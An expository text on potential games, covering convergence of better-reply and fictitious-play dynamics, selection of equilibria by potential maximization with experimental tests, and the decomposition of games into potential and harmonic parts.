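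The players don't have to agree on a rule, because random moves can also lead them to an equilibrium. Suppose that at every step each permitted move has probability at least $\varepsilon$, and that from every profile some path of at most $L$ moves leads to an equilibrium. Then, from any profile, the players reach an equilibrium within $L$ moves with probability at least $\varepsilon^L$. The probability that they have not reached one after $mL$ moves is at most $(1-\varepsilon^L)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

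It can matter whether players choose a better reply or the best one. *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications* (Zhao and Chai, 2024) includes a version of matching pennies with a third option.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | ½, ½ |
| **Pass** | ½, 0 | 1, ½ | 3, 3 |

If both players start with heads or tails, best replies follow the usual cycle forever. But when the row player has heads and the column player has tails, the row player can also gain by passing, which raises their payoff from 0 to 1. The column player then passes too, and both get 3 at the only pure equilibrium. So players reach this equilibrium if they sometimes settle for a smaller gain than the best reply gives.

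The same thing happens in large random games. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that, in two-player games with independent random payoffs, better replies very probably reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, while best replies very probably fail. When two players alternate best replies, the next move is almost always forced, so they cannot leave a cycle. With more players, several may want to move at once. The 2026 paper also reports that if a random game has a pure equilibrium and more players than strategies per player, best replies can almost always lead from any other profile to every pure equilibrium.

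### Congestion games with personal tastes

Milchtaich's 1996 paper studies congestion games in which each player picks one resource, such as a road, and has their own payoff function for each one. Weak acyclicity explains how players reach an equilibrium in these games. Better replies can cycle, as in the earlier six-move example with two players and three roads. Every improvement path ends if there are only two roads. With two players and any number of roads, a path ends if every move is a best reply that raises the mover's payoff.

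Three players choosing among three roads can cycle even if every move is a best reply. Suppose each player has a favourite road and a fallback. A player gets 4 for being alone on the favourite, 3 for being alone on the fallback, 2 for sharing the fallback with one other player, 1 for sharing the favourite with one other player, and 0 otherwise. These payoffs are ordered as in Milchtaich's example. The favourite and fallback are roads 3 and 2 respectively for player 1, roads 1 and 3 for player 2, and roads 2 and 1 for player 3.

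| Roads of players 1, 2, 3 | Move that continues the cycle | Mover's payoff | Move that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | player 1 to road 3 | 3 → 4 | player 2 to road 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | player 2 to road 3 | 1 → 2 | player 3 to road 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | player 3 to road 2 | 3 → 4 | player 1 to road 2 |
| 3, 3, 2 | player 1 to road 2 | 1 → 2 | player 2 to road 1 |
| 2, 3, 2 | player 2 to road 1 | 3 → 4 | player 3 to road 1 |
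| 2, 1, 2 | player 3 to road 1 | 1 → 2 | player 1 to road 3 |

At every profile in the cycle, two players want to move. If one of them moves, the cycle continues, but if the other does, the game reaches an equilibrium, with everyone alone on their favourite road or everyone alone on their fallback. If the mover is chosen by a coin toss each time, the players reach an equilibrium after two moves on average.

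Milchtaich proves that such an exit always exists. From any profile of a game with $n$ players and $r$ resources, some path of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best replies leads to an equilibrium. The proof lets one more player move at each stage and keeps the rest fixed. Suppose none of the first $k-1$ players can gain by moving, and player $k$ now moves to their best resource. This can set off the chain from the earlier proof that an equilibrium exists, in which each player moves at most once. The chain also leaves a gap where player $k$ used to be. Another player may gain by filling it, which leaves a gap elsewhere and can start a second chain. In this chain nobody returns to a resource they have left, so each player moves at most $r-1$ times. Together the two chains take at most $rk$ moves, and summing over $k=1,\dots,n$ gives the bound.

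### Moving in turn with full information

Games in which players act in turn and see all earlier moves are also weakly acyclic. As the last section showed, they can still have improvement cycles if some player has more than one decision point. Kukushkin proved in 2002 that no cycles remain if players can't change their plans at decision points that play doesn't reach.

Milchtaich uses a slightly stricter rule, under which a player may make a change only if no partial version of it gives them at least as high a payoff. The rule never prevents a player from reaching a best reply, because they can replace any change that breaks it with a smaller one that is at least as good. The rule also excludes cycles. If there were a cycle, there would be a part of the game tree, from some decision point downwards, in which exactly one player's plan changes. Each change to the plan there would have to raise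 that player's payoff within that part, since otherwise the rule would forbid including it. Nobody else's plan changes there, so the payoff would keep rising and the plan could never return to what it was, as a cycle requires.

### Recognising a weakly acyclic game

Alex Fabrikant, Aaron Jaggard and Michael Schapira proved in 2013 that a game is weakly acyclic, even when players may switch only to best replies, if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium. Having at least one in every subgame isn't enough.

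Another sufficient condition is that repeatedly deleting strategies that are never a best reply leaves only equilibria. Let each strategy's score be the number of rounds of deletion it survives. At a profile that isn't an equilibrium, any player whose strategy has the lowest score isn't playing a best reply. That player's best reply survives at least one more round, so switching to it raises the average score. The average score is therefore a weak potential.

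If the whole payoff table is available, testing directly whether a game is weakly acyclic takes little computation. The test marks the pure equilibria, then every profile with an arrow to a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The game is weakly acyclic if and only if every profile ends up marked, and the round in which a profile is marked gives the length of its shortest path to an equilibrium. For games with a short description and a huge table, Zhao and Chai cite a result of Vahab Mirrokni and Skopalik that deciding weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete. In practice, weak acyclicity is therefore proved from the structure of a game.

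### Replying to the past

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, all players move in every round. Each counts how often the others have used each strategy so far, then plays a best reply as if the others chose their strategies at random with those frequencies.

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that the frequencies of actions under fictitious play approach the set of equilibria in every game whose best replies, including those to mixed strategies, are the same as in some common-payoff game. This covers all finite games with an exact or weighted potential.

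It may seem surprising that fictitious play converges although everyone moves at once. The explanation is that the frequencies move less and less. Let $\Phi$ be the expected potential when players randomise according to the frequencies after round $t$, and let $g_t$ be the total of the gains each player could make by a best reply. Round $t+1$ shifts each frequency by at most $1/(t+1)$, so the effect of several players shifting together is only of order $1/(t+1)^2$. For some constant $c$, $\Phi$ therefore rises by at least

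$$\frac{g_t}{t+1}-\frac{c}{(t+1)^2}.$$

Since $\Phi$ is bounded and the second terms have a finite sum, the first terms also have a finite sum. The sum of $1/(t+1)$ is infinite, so $g_t$ can't stay above any positive number. Nor can $g_t$ keep rising back above one, because the frequencies change so slowly that each rise would last for a fixed share of the time elapsed and add a fixed amount to the sum.

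The frequencies can converge without the players ever coordinating. Suppose the two people who want to meet start at different places. Each goes to where the other was, so they swap places. Each has now seen the other once at each place and is indifferent between them. If both return to where they began, they miss each other again, and this can continue forever. The frequencies tend to one half, which is the mixed equilibrium, but the two never meet, whereas in that equilibrium they would meet half the time. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* cites an example by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps as a reason to doubt that this notion of convergence suits coordination games.

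Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's own version had the players update in turn, which makes the analysis much simpler. Consider a two-player game with an ordinal potential and no ties, and suppose the row player switches from $i$ to $k$ just after seeing the column player use $j$. Against the column player's earlier play, $i$ was at least as good as $k$, and once $j$ is included, $k$ is at least as good as $i$. Since there are no ties, $k$ must be better than $i$ against $j$ itself. The switch is therefore a profitable move from the current profile, and the same argument applies to the column player's next switch. Fictitious play in turns thus follows improvement paths and must settle on a pure equilibrium. Berger conjectured that the simultaneous version also converges in almost all such games.

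### How slow fictitious play can be

Monderer and Shapley's theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a two-player game in which convergence takes a very long time. Both players receive the payoff shown in the table.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
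| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 11 form a spiral from the bottom left corner to the middle. The profile worth 11 is the only pure equilibrium, and players who start in the corner and switch to best replies one at a time reach it in ten moves.

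Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but at each stop the player who could gain switches only when the new strategy would have earned more in total over all past rounds. The new strategy gains only 1 per round on the old one, which has a long lead from earlier rounds. If players stay put when they are indifferent, they spend 7 rounds at the profile with payoff 3, then 28, 141, 846, 5,923, 47,384 and 426,457 rounds at the next six, and 4,264,570 at the profile with payoff 10. The stay at a profile with payoff k is about k times as long as the stay before it. They first play the equilibrium in round 4,745,360.

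For an even number $n$ of strategies per player, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at least like $4^n\,((n/2-2)!)^4$, no matter how the players break ties. If the starting profile is random, the lower bound on the expected number of rounds is smaller by a factor of only $n^2$.

With many players, fictitious play can be slower still. On the snake game described above, Anagnostides and colleagues show that it stays at the $k$-th profile of the snake for at least $(k-1)!$ rounds. The snake's length is proportional to $2^n$, so the total is doubly exponential in the number of players. They also consider follow the regularised leader, a family of learning rules that give every strategy some probability and gradually shift it towards those with the best record. In two-player common-payoff games with $m$ strategies each, the number of rounds these rules need to come close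 to an equilibrium can grow like $2^{m\log m}$. Like fictitious play, they are slow because they respond to the whole history of play. Gradient ascent, which responds to the current payoffs instead, reaches the same accuracy in polynomial time.

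## Choosing among several equilibria with the potential

When a game has several pure equilibria, improvement paths can end at any of them, depending on where the players start and who moves first. One can instead use the potential to predict that the players will end up at a potential maximizer, a profile where $P$ is highest, regardless of where they start or who moves first. Every potential maximizer is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not maximize $P$.

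The prediction is well defined because the exact potentials of a game differ only by constants, so they are all highest at the same profiles. Ordinal potentials of the same game can be highest at different profiles. In a game with two separate equilibria, raising an ordinal potential at either one by any amount gives another ordinal potential, so the highest profile depends on which potential we choose. Monderer and Shapley wrote that "at least technically" the exact potential defines a refinement concept, which is a rule for keeping some equilibria and discarding others. This does not establish that players follow the rule.

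### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but only if both hunt it.

| Payoffs | Stag | Hare | | Potential $P$ | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | | **Stag** | 0 | −1 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | | **Hare** | −1 | 2 |

Setting $P=0$ at (Stag, Stag) and adding up the deviation gains gives the values on the right. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. The potential is highest at (Hare, Hare), the safe equilibrium, where each hunter gets 3 instead of the 4 they would get at (Stag, Stag).

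The difference of 2 arises because a hunter who deviates alone loses 3 when both are hunting hare and only 1 when both are hunting stag. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 notion of risk dominance compares the same losses. Szabó and Borsos describe it as picking the strategy that does better against an opponent who chooses at random with equal probabilities. Here hare yields 3 against such an opponent and stag yields 2 on average. Goeree and Holt (2005) note in *An experimental study of costly coordination* that potential maximization and risk dominance agree in every symmetric 2×2 game.

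Potential maximization and risk dominance also agree in asymmetric 2×2 games with an exact potential and two strict equilibria, from which each player loses by deviating alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. If $P$ equals $m$ and $m'$ at the two profiles that are not equilibria, the product at an equilibrium where $P=p$ is $(p-m)(p-m')$, which is larger at the equilibrium with the larger $p$. In the battle of the sexes, $P$ is 2 at both equilibria and both products are 6, so neither criterion distinguishes between them.

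One objection is that the rule ignores how high the payoffs are in each equilibrium. If each hunter got an extra 100 whenever the other hunted stag, the stag equilibrium would give 104 each, but $P$ would stay the same, so the rule would still predict hare. This prediction is reasonable for a hunter who cares only about their own payoff and takes the other's choice as given. It seems less convincing when both hunters can see the 104 and expect each other to be drawn to it.

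### Revising with noise

The best-known argument for the potential maximizer is due to Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, who studied players on a lattice who interact with their neighbours. In each period chance picks one player, who may revise while the others stand still. The player usually chooses a good reply but sometimes makes a mistake, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. With noise $\tau>0$, player $i$ chooses strategy $a$ with probability

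$$\frac{e^{u_i(a,s_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b,s_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

This is the log-linear or logit rule. As $\tau$ shrinks it approaches the best reply, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches a random choice. For a game with an exact potential, the share of time the players spend at profile $s$ in the long run is

$$\pi(s)=\frac{e^{P(s)/\tau}}{\sum_t e^{P(t)/\tau}}.$$

To derive this, take two profiles $s$ and $t$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. Player $i$ gets the chance to revise with probability $1/n$. The denominator in the choice rule depends only on the others' strategies, so it has the same value, say $Z$, for a move from $s$ to $t$ and for the move back. If the players are at each profile with probability $\pi$, and $C$ is the sum in the denominator of $\pi$, the probability of seeing a move from $s$ to $t$ is

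$$\pi(s)\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{e^{u_i(t)/\tau}}{Z}=\frac{e^{[P(s)+u_i(t)]/\tau}}{nCZ},$$

and the probability of seeing the reverse move is

$$\frac{e^{[P(t)+u_i(s)]/\tau}}{nCZ}.$$

These are equal because $P(t)-P(s)=u_i(t)-u_i(s)$, which is the definition of an exact potential. Physicists call this equality detailed balance. Since the probability moving between any two profiles is the same in both directions, $\pi$ stays the same from one period to the next. Noise lets the players reach any profile from any other, and a reviser may also keep their strategy, so $\pi$ is the only such distribution and the distribution of play approaches it from every starting profile.

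In the stag hunt with $\tau=1$, the four profiles have weights $e^0$, $e^{-1}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^2$, which add up to 9.12. The hunters spend 0.81 of the time both hunting hare and 0.11 both hunting stag. At other noise levels the shares are:

| Noise $\tau$ | Both hare | Both stag | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

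As the noise goes to zero, the share of time that play spends at potential maximizers goes to one. Szabó and Borsos compare these maximizers to the ground state of a physical system and the noise to its temperature.

At low noise, play can take a very long time to settle into its long-run pattern. With $\tau=0.1$, hunters who begin with stag need about 44,000 revisions on average to reach the hare equilibrium, and about 20 trillion to leave it. Anyone who watched a few hundred revisions would almost certainly see only the equilibrium where play started.

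At higher noise, the maximizer may be the most likely profile and still be unlikely. For the twenty radio operators in a circle, the potential is highest at the two profiles where the channels alternate. With $\tau=1$, the operators spend only 0.4% of the time at those two profiles, because so many others have nearly as high a potential. With $\tau=0.2$, they spend 99% of the time there. How low the noise must be for the maximizers to be likely therefore depends on the number of players as well as on the payoffs.

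### What breaks the result

Blume's conclusion needs all of its assumptions: an exact potential, one reviser at a time, and mistakes that follow the logit rule.

With a weighted potential, a player with a large weight responds more sharply to changes in $P$ than a player with a small one, as if they had different amounts of noise, and detailed balance fails. In the earlier example of a weighted potential game, the payoffs were 2 and 1 at (T,L), 1 and 4 at (B,R), and 0 for both players elsewhere. The weighted potential is higher at (B,R), but at low noise the players spend equal time at the two equilibria, because the smallest loss from a mistake is 1 at each, for the column player at (T,L) and for the row player at (B,R). If we lower the row player's payoff at (B,R) to 0.9, that equilibrium becomes the easier one to leave and low-noise play settles on (T,L), although the weighted potential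 is still higher at (B,R).

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) showed in *The logit-response dynamics* that low-noise play need not select the potential maximizer outside exact potential games. In generalized ordinal potential games, it need not even settle on an equilibrium.

They also showed that the result can fail when the potential is exact if several players can revise at once. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2017) gives an example from Pierre Coucheney and colleagues. Two players choose A or B, and both get 1 unless both choose B, in which case both get 0. The common payoff is itself the potential. At (A,A), either player could switch to B alone and still get 1, so under the logit rule each picks A or B with equal probability. If they sometimes revise together, a quarter of the joint revisions from (A,A) end at (B,B), which isn't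 an equilibrium, and lowering the noise doesn't change that share. The example also contradicts a theorem in the 2010 paper, which the 2017 paper corrects by adding a condition that excludes such ties.

The type of mistake matters too. In the stag hunt, one error is enough to start the move out of either equilibrium. If a reviser errs with the same small probability however much payoff the error loses, the hunters therefore spend equal time in each equilibrium. The difference in $P$ no longer matters, because it only measured how much payoff the errors lost.

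Part of the result survives. *Robust stochastic stability*, by Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, proves that the logit rule selects the potential maximizer under every revision scheme in symmetric two-action games that are supermodular, meaning that the higher action becomes more attractive to a player as more of the others choose it. The stag hunt is one of these games. If both hunters revise in every period with $\tau=1$, they both hunt hare 0.72 of the time and both hunt stag 0.02 of the time. They choose different actions more often than when they revise one at a time.

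The 2017 paper proves a weaker result for a much wider class of games. If some sequence of best replies leads from every profile to a strict equilibrium, and each player sometimes revises alone, then low-noise play settles on strict equilibria. This is because players give up no payoff by following best replies to a strict equilibrium, but a player who deviates from one always does. The theorem does not identify which strict equilibrium the players reach.

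### The minimum-effort experiments

The stag hunt is the smallest case of a game in which everyone's reward depends on the least anyone does. Write 1 for stag and 0 for hare, and each hunter gets 4 times the lower of the two numbers, minus 3 times their own, plus 3. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people play a larger version for money. Each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in cents,

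$$20\times(\text{lowest effort in the group})-10\times(\text{own effort})+60.$$

Each subject earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned 10 cents. As with Sen's three workers, any common effort is an equilibrium. The subjects did not talk, and they learned the group's lowest effort after each round.

Subjects quickly lowered their effort. By the last round, over three-quarters chose effort 1, the level played in the equilibrium that is worst for all of them among the seven. When the experimenters made effort free, so that the middle term disappeared, 96% chose 7 by the last round.

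Monderer and Shapley noticed that the potential accounts for both results. With $a$ for the reward per unit of the minimum and $b$ for the cost per unit of effort, it is

$$P(x)=a\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)-b\,(x_1+\dots+x_n).$$

When everyone chooses the same effort $e$, the potential is $P=(a-nb)e$, so it is highest at effort 1 if $a<nb$ and at effort 7 if $a>nb$. With 15 people, $a=20$ and $b=10$, each extra unit of common effort lowers $P$ by 130. If effort is free ($b=0$), each extra unit raises $P$ by 20.

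Van Huyck and colleagues also ran the paid-effort game with pairs. In that case $a=nb$, so $P$ is the same at all seven equilibria and the rule can't be used to choose among them. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the rule. Most pairs reached effort 7 when the same two people stayed together, but choices varied a lot when partners changed at random.

Monderer and Shapley warned, with good reason, that the match might be a coincidence. When effort is free, 7 is at least as good as any other choice whatever the rest do, so almost any theory predicts it. The remaining evidence comes from large groups with costly effort, where doubt about the others' choices is enough to explain the result. Suppose a member of a group of 15 is choosing between 1 and 7 and thinks each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 gives the higher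 expected payoff only if $q^{14}>1/2$, so $q$ must be above 95%. With one partner, $q$ only has to be above 50%.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, bases an explanation on this kind of uncertainty and doesn't need a potential. The players adapt as they learn, and the idea of stability is borrowed from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Separating this explanation from the one based on the potential requires varying the costs while keeping the groups small.

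### Later tests

In Goeree and Holt's experiment, paired subjects each chose an effort from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the two efforts, in pennies, minus $c$ times their own. Partners changed at random for ten rounds. The value of $c$ was 1/4 in three sessions of ten people and 3/4 in three others. Matching one's partner is the best reply at both values, so every common effort is an equilibrium and a theory based only on best replies predicts no difference between the sessions. The potential is highest at 170 when $nc<1$ and at 110 when $nc>1$, so it predicts a large difference.

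Average effort started near the middle of the range in every session, but the sessions had separated by the fifth round. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. All three low-cost sessions finished above all three high-cost ones, which would happen by chance one time in twenty.

So the direction was right, but the efforts stopped well short of 170 and 110. Two further sessions of twenty rounds showed no drift to the ends of the range either. To explain the gap, Goeree and Holt let each player choose an effort with a probability proportional to $e^{(\text{expected payoff})/\mu}$, where the others are choosing in the same noisy way. In the two-player game this gives an equation for the density $f$ of efforts and its cumulative distribution $F$:

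$$\mu f'(e)=f(e)\,[1-F(e)-c].$$

The bracket is the gain from a little more effort, which always costs $c$ but raises the minimum only if the partner is working harder, and that has probability $1-F(e)$. The solution maximises the expected potential plus $\mu$ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. Blume's distribution maximises the same expression when the players' choices may be correlated, so the two models are closely related.

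They estimated $\mu=7.4$ from the two-player sessions and used it to predict play in new three-player games, where the reward was either the lowest effort or the median effort.

| Game | Cost $c$ | Predicted average | Observed average, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, minimum | 1/4 | 154 | 159 |
| Two players, minimum | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, minimum | 1/10 | 154 | stuck near 170 |
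| Three players, minimum | 1/2 | 129 | close to the prediction |
| Three players, median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Three players, median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Three players, median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The first two rows are fitted, and the rest are predictions. The predictions get the order right throughout and the size roughly right, which is fairly good for a model with one estimated parameter.

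The potential also helps explain an older finding. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer found that coordination worsens with group size, with the largest drop between two and three players. They suggested that beliefs about other people become harder to pin down with a third person. But their cost was 1/2, so $nc$ rose from 1 to 1.5 at that step. In Goeree and Holt's three-player game with a cost of 1/10, effort went up.

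The potential does not account for a group's history of play. Of the three high-cost sessions with pairs, one started lower than the others and ended at 112, while the other two ended at 131 and 135. The potential cannot distinguish these sessions because their payoffs were identical. In median-effort experiments that Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1991, with a different payoff formula, the median stayed at its first-round value in all twelve sessions. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) compares the traditional and adaptive theories of selection on data of this kind, in which subjects are unsure only about each other's choices.

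Another difficulty arises in the median game with $c=0.4$, where $P$ is highest when two players choose 170 and the third chooses 110, since the third player's effort doesn't affect the median. Three strangers have no way to agree on who chooses 110. In the two sessions at this cost, 35 of the 54 final choices were within 10 of either end of the range, which looks like some players trying for each role.

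A different kind of test changes what the players care about. Suppose each of two players gives weight $1-\alpha$ to their own earnings and $\alpha$ to their partner's. The potential of the minimum-effort game becomes

$$\min(x_1,x_2)-(1-\alpha)\,c\,(x_1+x_2),$$

so high effort maximises it whenever $2(1-\alpha)c<1$. At $c=3/4$ this requires $\alpha>1/3$. In the stag hunt the same calculation gives a potential difference of $2-6\alpha$ in favour of hare, and stag takes over at the same point. Roy Chen and Yan Chen tested a model of this sort in 2011, at costs where self-interested players should sink to low effort. Subjects who felt a strong common identity with their partners learned to coordinate on high effort. This is a partial answer to the complaint that the potential ignores welfare: it includes as much concern for others as the players themselves have. It also makes the rule harder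 to refute, since one can nearly always find some $\alpha$ that fits, unless something else measures it.

### When players are not quite sure of the payoffs

The potential maximizer can be justified without assuming that players learn or make mistakes. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked which equilibria survive when players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs. They called an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the original ones has an equilibrium that plays almost the same way.

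The stag equilibrium fails this test. Let chance draw a number $k=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The first hunter learns only which of the sets $\{0\},\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\dots$ contains $k$. The second learns which of the sets $\{0,1\},\{2,3\},\dots$ contains it. If $k=0$, the first hunter has a broken spear and always prefers hare. Otherwise the payoffs are those in the table.

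When the second hunter learns that $k$ is 0 or 1, the chance that it is 0 is slightly more than one half. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins in with probability at least 3/4, so the second hunter hunts hare. When the first hunter learns that $k$ is 1 or 2, it is more likely to be 1, in which case the second hunter hunts hare, so the first hunter does too. The same reasoning applies at each higher $k$, so nobody ever hunts stag, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. This kind of argument doesn't eliminate the hare equilibrium. Even if the first hunter were certain to hunt stag at $k=0$, the second hunter would give that a chance of only about one half and still prefer hare.

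Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proves that whenever an exact potential has a unique maximizer, that profile is robust to disturbances like the broken spear, in which every player either has the original payoffs or is committed to a single action that is best for them whatever happens. Let the original payoffs hold for everyone with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Write $G^*$ for the highest value of the potential, $G'$ for the second highest and $G''$ for the lowest. Then the disturbed game has an equilibrium in which the players choose the maximizer with probability at least

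$$1-\varepsilon\,\frac{G^*-G''}{G^*-G'}.$$

The proof takes the expected value of the potential over everything the players might know and maximizes it while holding the committed players to their commitments. The result is an equilibrium, because an uncommitted player's gain from a change of plan equals the change in the expected potential. Let $q$ be the probability that the players end up at the maximizer. The expected potential is at most $qG^*+(1-q)G'$. It is also at least $(1-\varepsilon)G^*+\varepsilon G''$, since one option is for all the uncommitted players to play their part in the maximizer. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. For the stag hunt the bound is $1-1.5\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ both hunters choose hare at least 98.5% of the time.

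An earlier test by Kajii and Morris covers the stag hunt. It measures how confident each player must be that the others will play their part before playing their own is a best reply. An equilibrium passes if these probabilities add up to less than 1. For hare they are 1/4 and 1/4, so it passes. Ui gives a game for which this test is inconclusive, in which both players receive the payoff shown.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
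|---|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **$b$** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **$c$** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three profiles on the diagonal are equilibria, and for each of them the required probabilities add up to more than 1. At $(a,a)$ each player needs a probability of at least 3/5. But $(a,a)$ is the only profile where the common payoff, and so the potential, reaches 4, so it is robust by Ui's theorem, with a bound of $1-4\varepsilon$.

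The theorem does not exclude other robust equilibria, and it covers only disturbances with committed players. The restriction to committed players matters when the maximizer isn't unique. Suppose three players each choose one of two actions, and each gets 0 if all three choose the same action and 1 otherwise. The six profiles with payoff 1 maximize the potential. Every small disturbance with committed players leaves an equilibrium near this set, but some small disturbances with more complicated payoffs do not.

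*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*, by Oyama and Takahashi, shows that in supermodular games with two actions, a profile where everyone takes the higher action or everyone takes the lower one is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. This is a looser kind of potential that has to bound the players' best replies only from one side. The equivalence fails for profiles in which some players take the higher action and others the lower.

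## Measuring how far a game is from having a potential

Few games pass the loop test, and some fail by much more than others. A loop sum of 2 hardly matters in a game where players gain or lose hundreds, but it can outweigh everything else in a game with small payoffs. To measure how far a game is from having a potential, Candogan and colleagues split every finite game into three parts that add up to the original payoffs.

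- The nonstrategic part depends only on the other players' choices, like the $W_i$ terms earlier. It affects no one's incentives.
- The potential part has an exact potential.
- The harmonic part has gains that balance at every profile. If we list every deviation open to every player at that profile, the gains and losses add up to zero.

The split is unique once we require each player's potential and harmonic payoffs to average zero over that player's own strategies.

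### A worked example

The earlier game with payoffs (2,1) at (T,L), (1,4) at (B,R) and (0,0) elsewhere has a weighted potential but no exact one. Its loop sum is 2. Only two edges meet at each corner of the square, so the harmonic gains balance there only if the same amount flows in along one edge and out along the other. The harmonic gain must therefore be the same on all four edges, so it is 2/4 = 0.5 on each.

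| Move | Deviator | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T,L) to (B,L) | row | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| (B,L) to (B,R) | column | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (B,R) to (T,R) | row | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (T,R) to (T,L) | column | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gains in the last column add up to zero, so the game they describe has a potential. Setting the potential to 0 at (T,L) gives the values 0, −2.5, 1 and −0.5 around the loop. Every gain keeps its sign, so every arrow in the flow diagram keeps its direction.

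The same split in payoffs looks like this:

| | Original | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(T,L)** | 2, 1 | 1.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.5 |
| **(T,R)** | 0, 0 | −0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **(B,L)** | 0, 0 | −1.25, −1.75 | 0.25, −0.25 | 1, 2 |
| **(B,R)** | 1, 4 | 0.75, 1.75 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 2 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies with stakes of 0.25. Subtracting it from the original game leaves the nearest game with an exact potential, with payoffs (2.25, 0.75), (−0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, 0.25) and (1.25, 3.75). Since the harmonic payoffs add up to zero at every profile, the players could reach this game without outside money if one paid the other 0.25 at each profile.

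The nearest potential game minimizes the total squared error in the deviation gains. Raising the potential slightly at one profile changes the errors on all the edges that meet there. At the best fit, this change must leave the total squared error the same to first order, which happens only if the errors on those edges, each counted outwards from the profile, add up to zero. This balance holds at every profile, so the remaining errors form a harmonic game.

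### Computing the split

For larger games, finding the potential part means solving one linear equation per profile. When all players have equally many strategies, Lin and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only averages. They subtract from each player's payoff its average over that player's own strategies, then add up the results. They split this sum into pieces that depend on one player's strategy, on two players' strategies, and so on. Dividing each piece by the number of players it depends on and adding the pieces gives the potential.

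In the example, the one-player pieces are 0.25 for T, −0.25 for B, −0.75 for L and 0.75 for R. The two-player piece is 2 when the players coordinate and −2 when they don't, and we halve it. The potential is then 0.25 − 0.75 + 1 = 0.5 at (T,L) and −0.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 1.5 at (B,R). The difference is 1, as before.

For two players, this also extends Sandholm's test, which centers each payoff matrix by removing its row and column averages, then compares the results. The average of the two centered matrices belongs to the potential part, and half their difference is the harmonic part, which is zero exactly when the centered matrices are equal.

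Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes illustrates the division. Suppose paper beats rock for 1, rock beats scissors for 2 and scissors beat paper for 3. Against an opponent who picks at random, rock and scissors each earn 1/3 on average and paper earns −2/3. These averages make up the potential part, which measures what a strategy earns in general. The harmonic part measures how a strategy's earnings depend on the particular opponent. Here it is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 2, the average of the three stakes.

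### Games that are entirely harmonic

Matching pennies has no potential part. At every profile, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2, so the gains from switching sum to zero.

A harmonic game can have a pure equilibrium only where every player is indifferent between all their strategies. At an equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies, and since the gains from all such switches add up to zero, they must all be zero. Candogan and colleagues prove that almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium.

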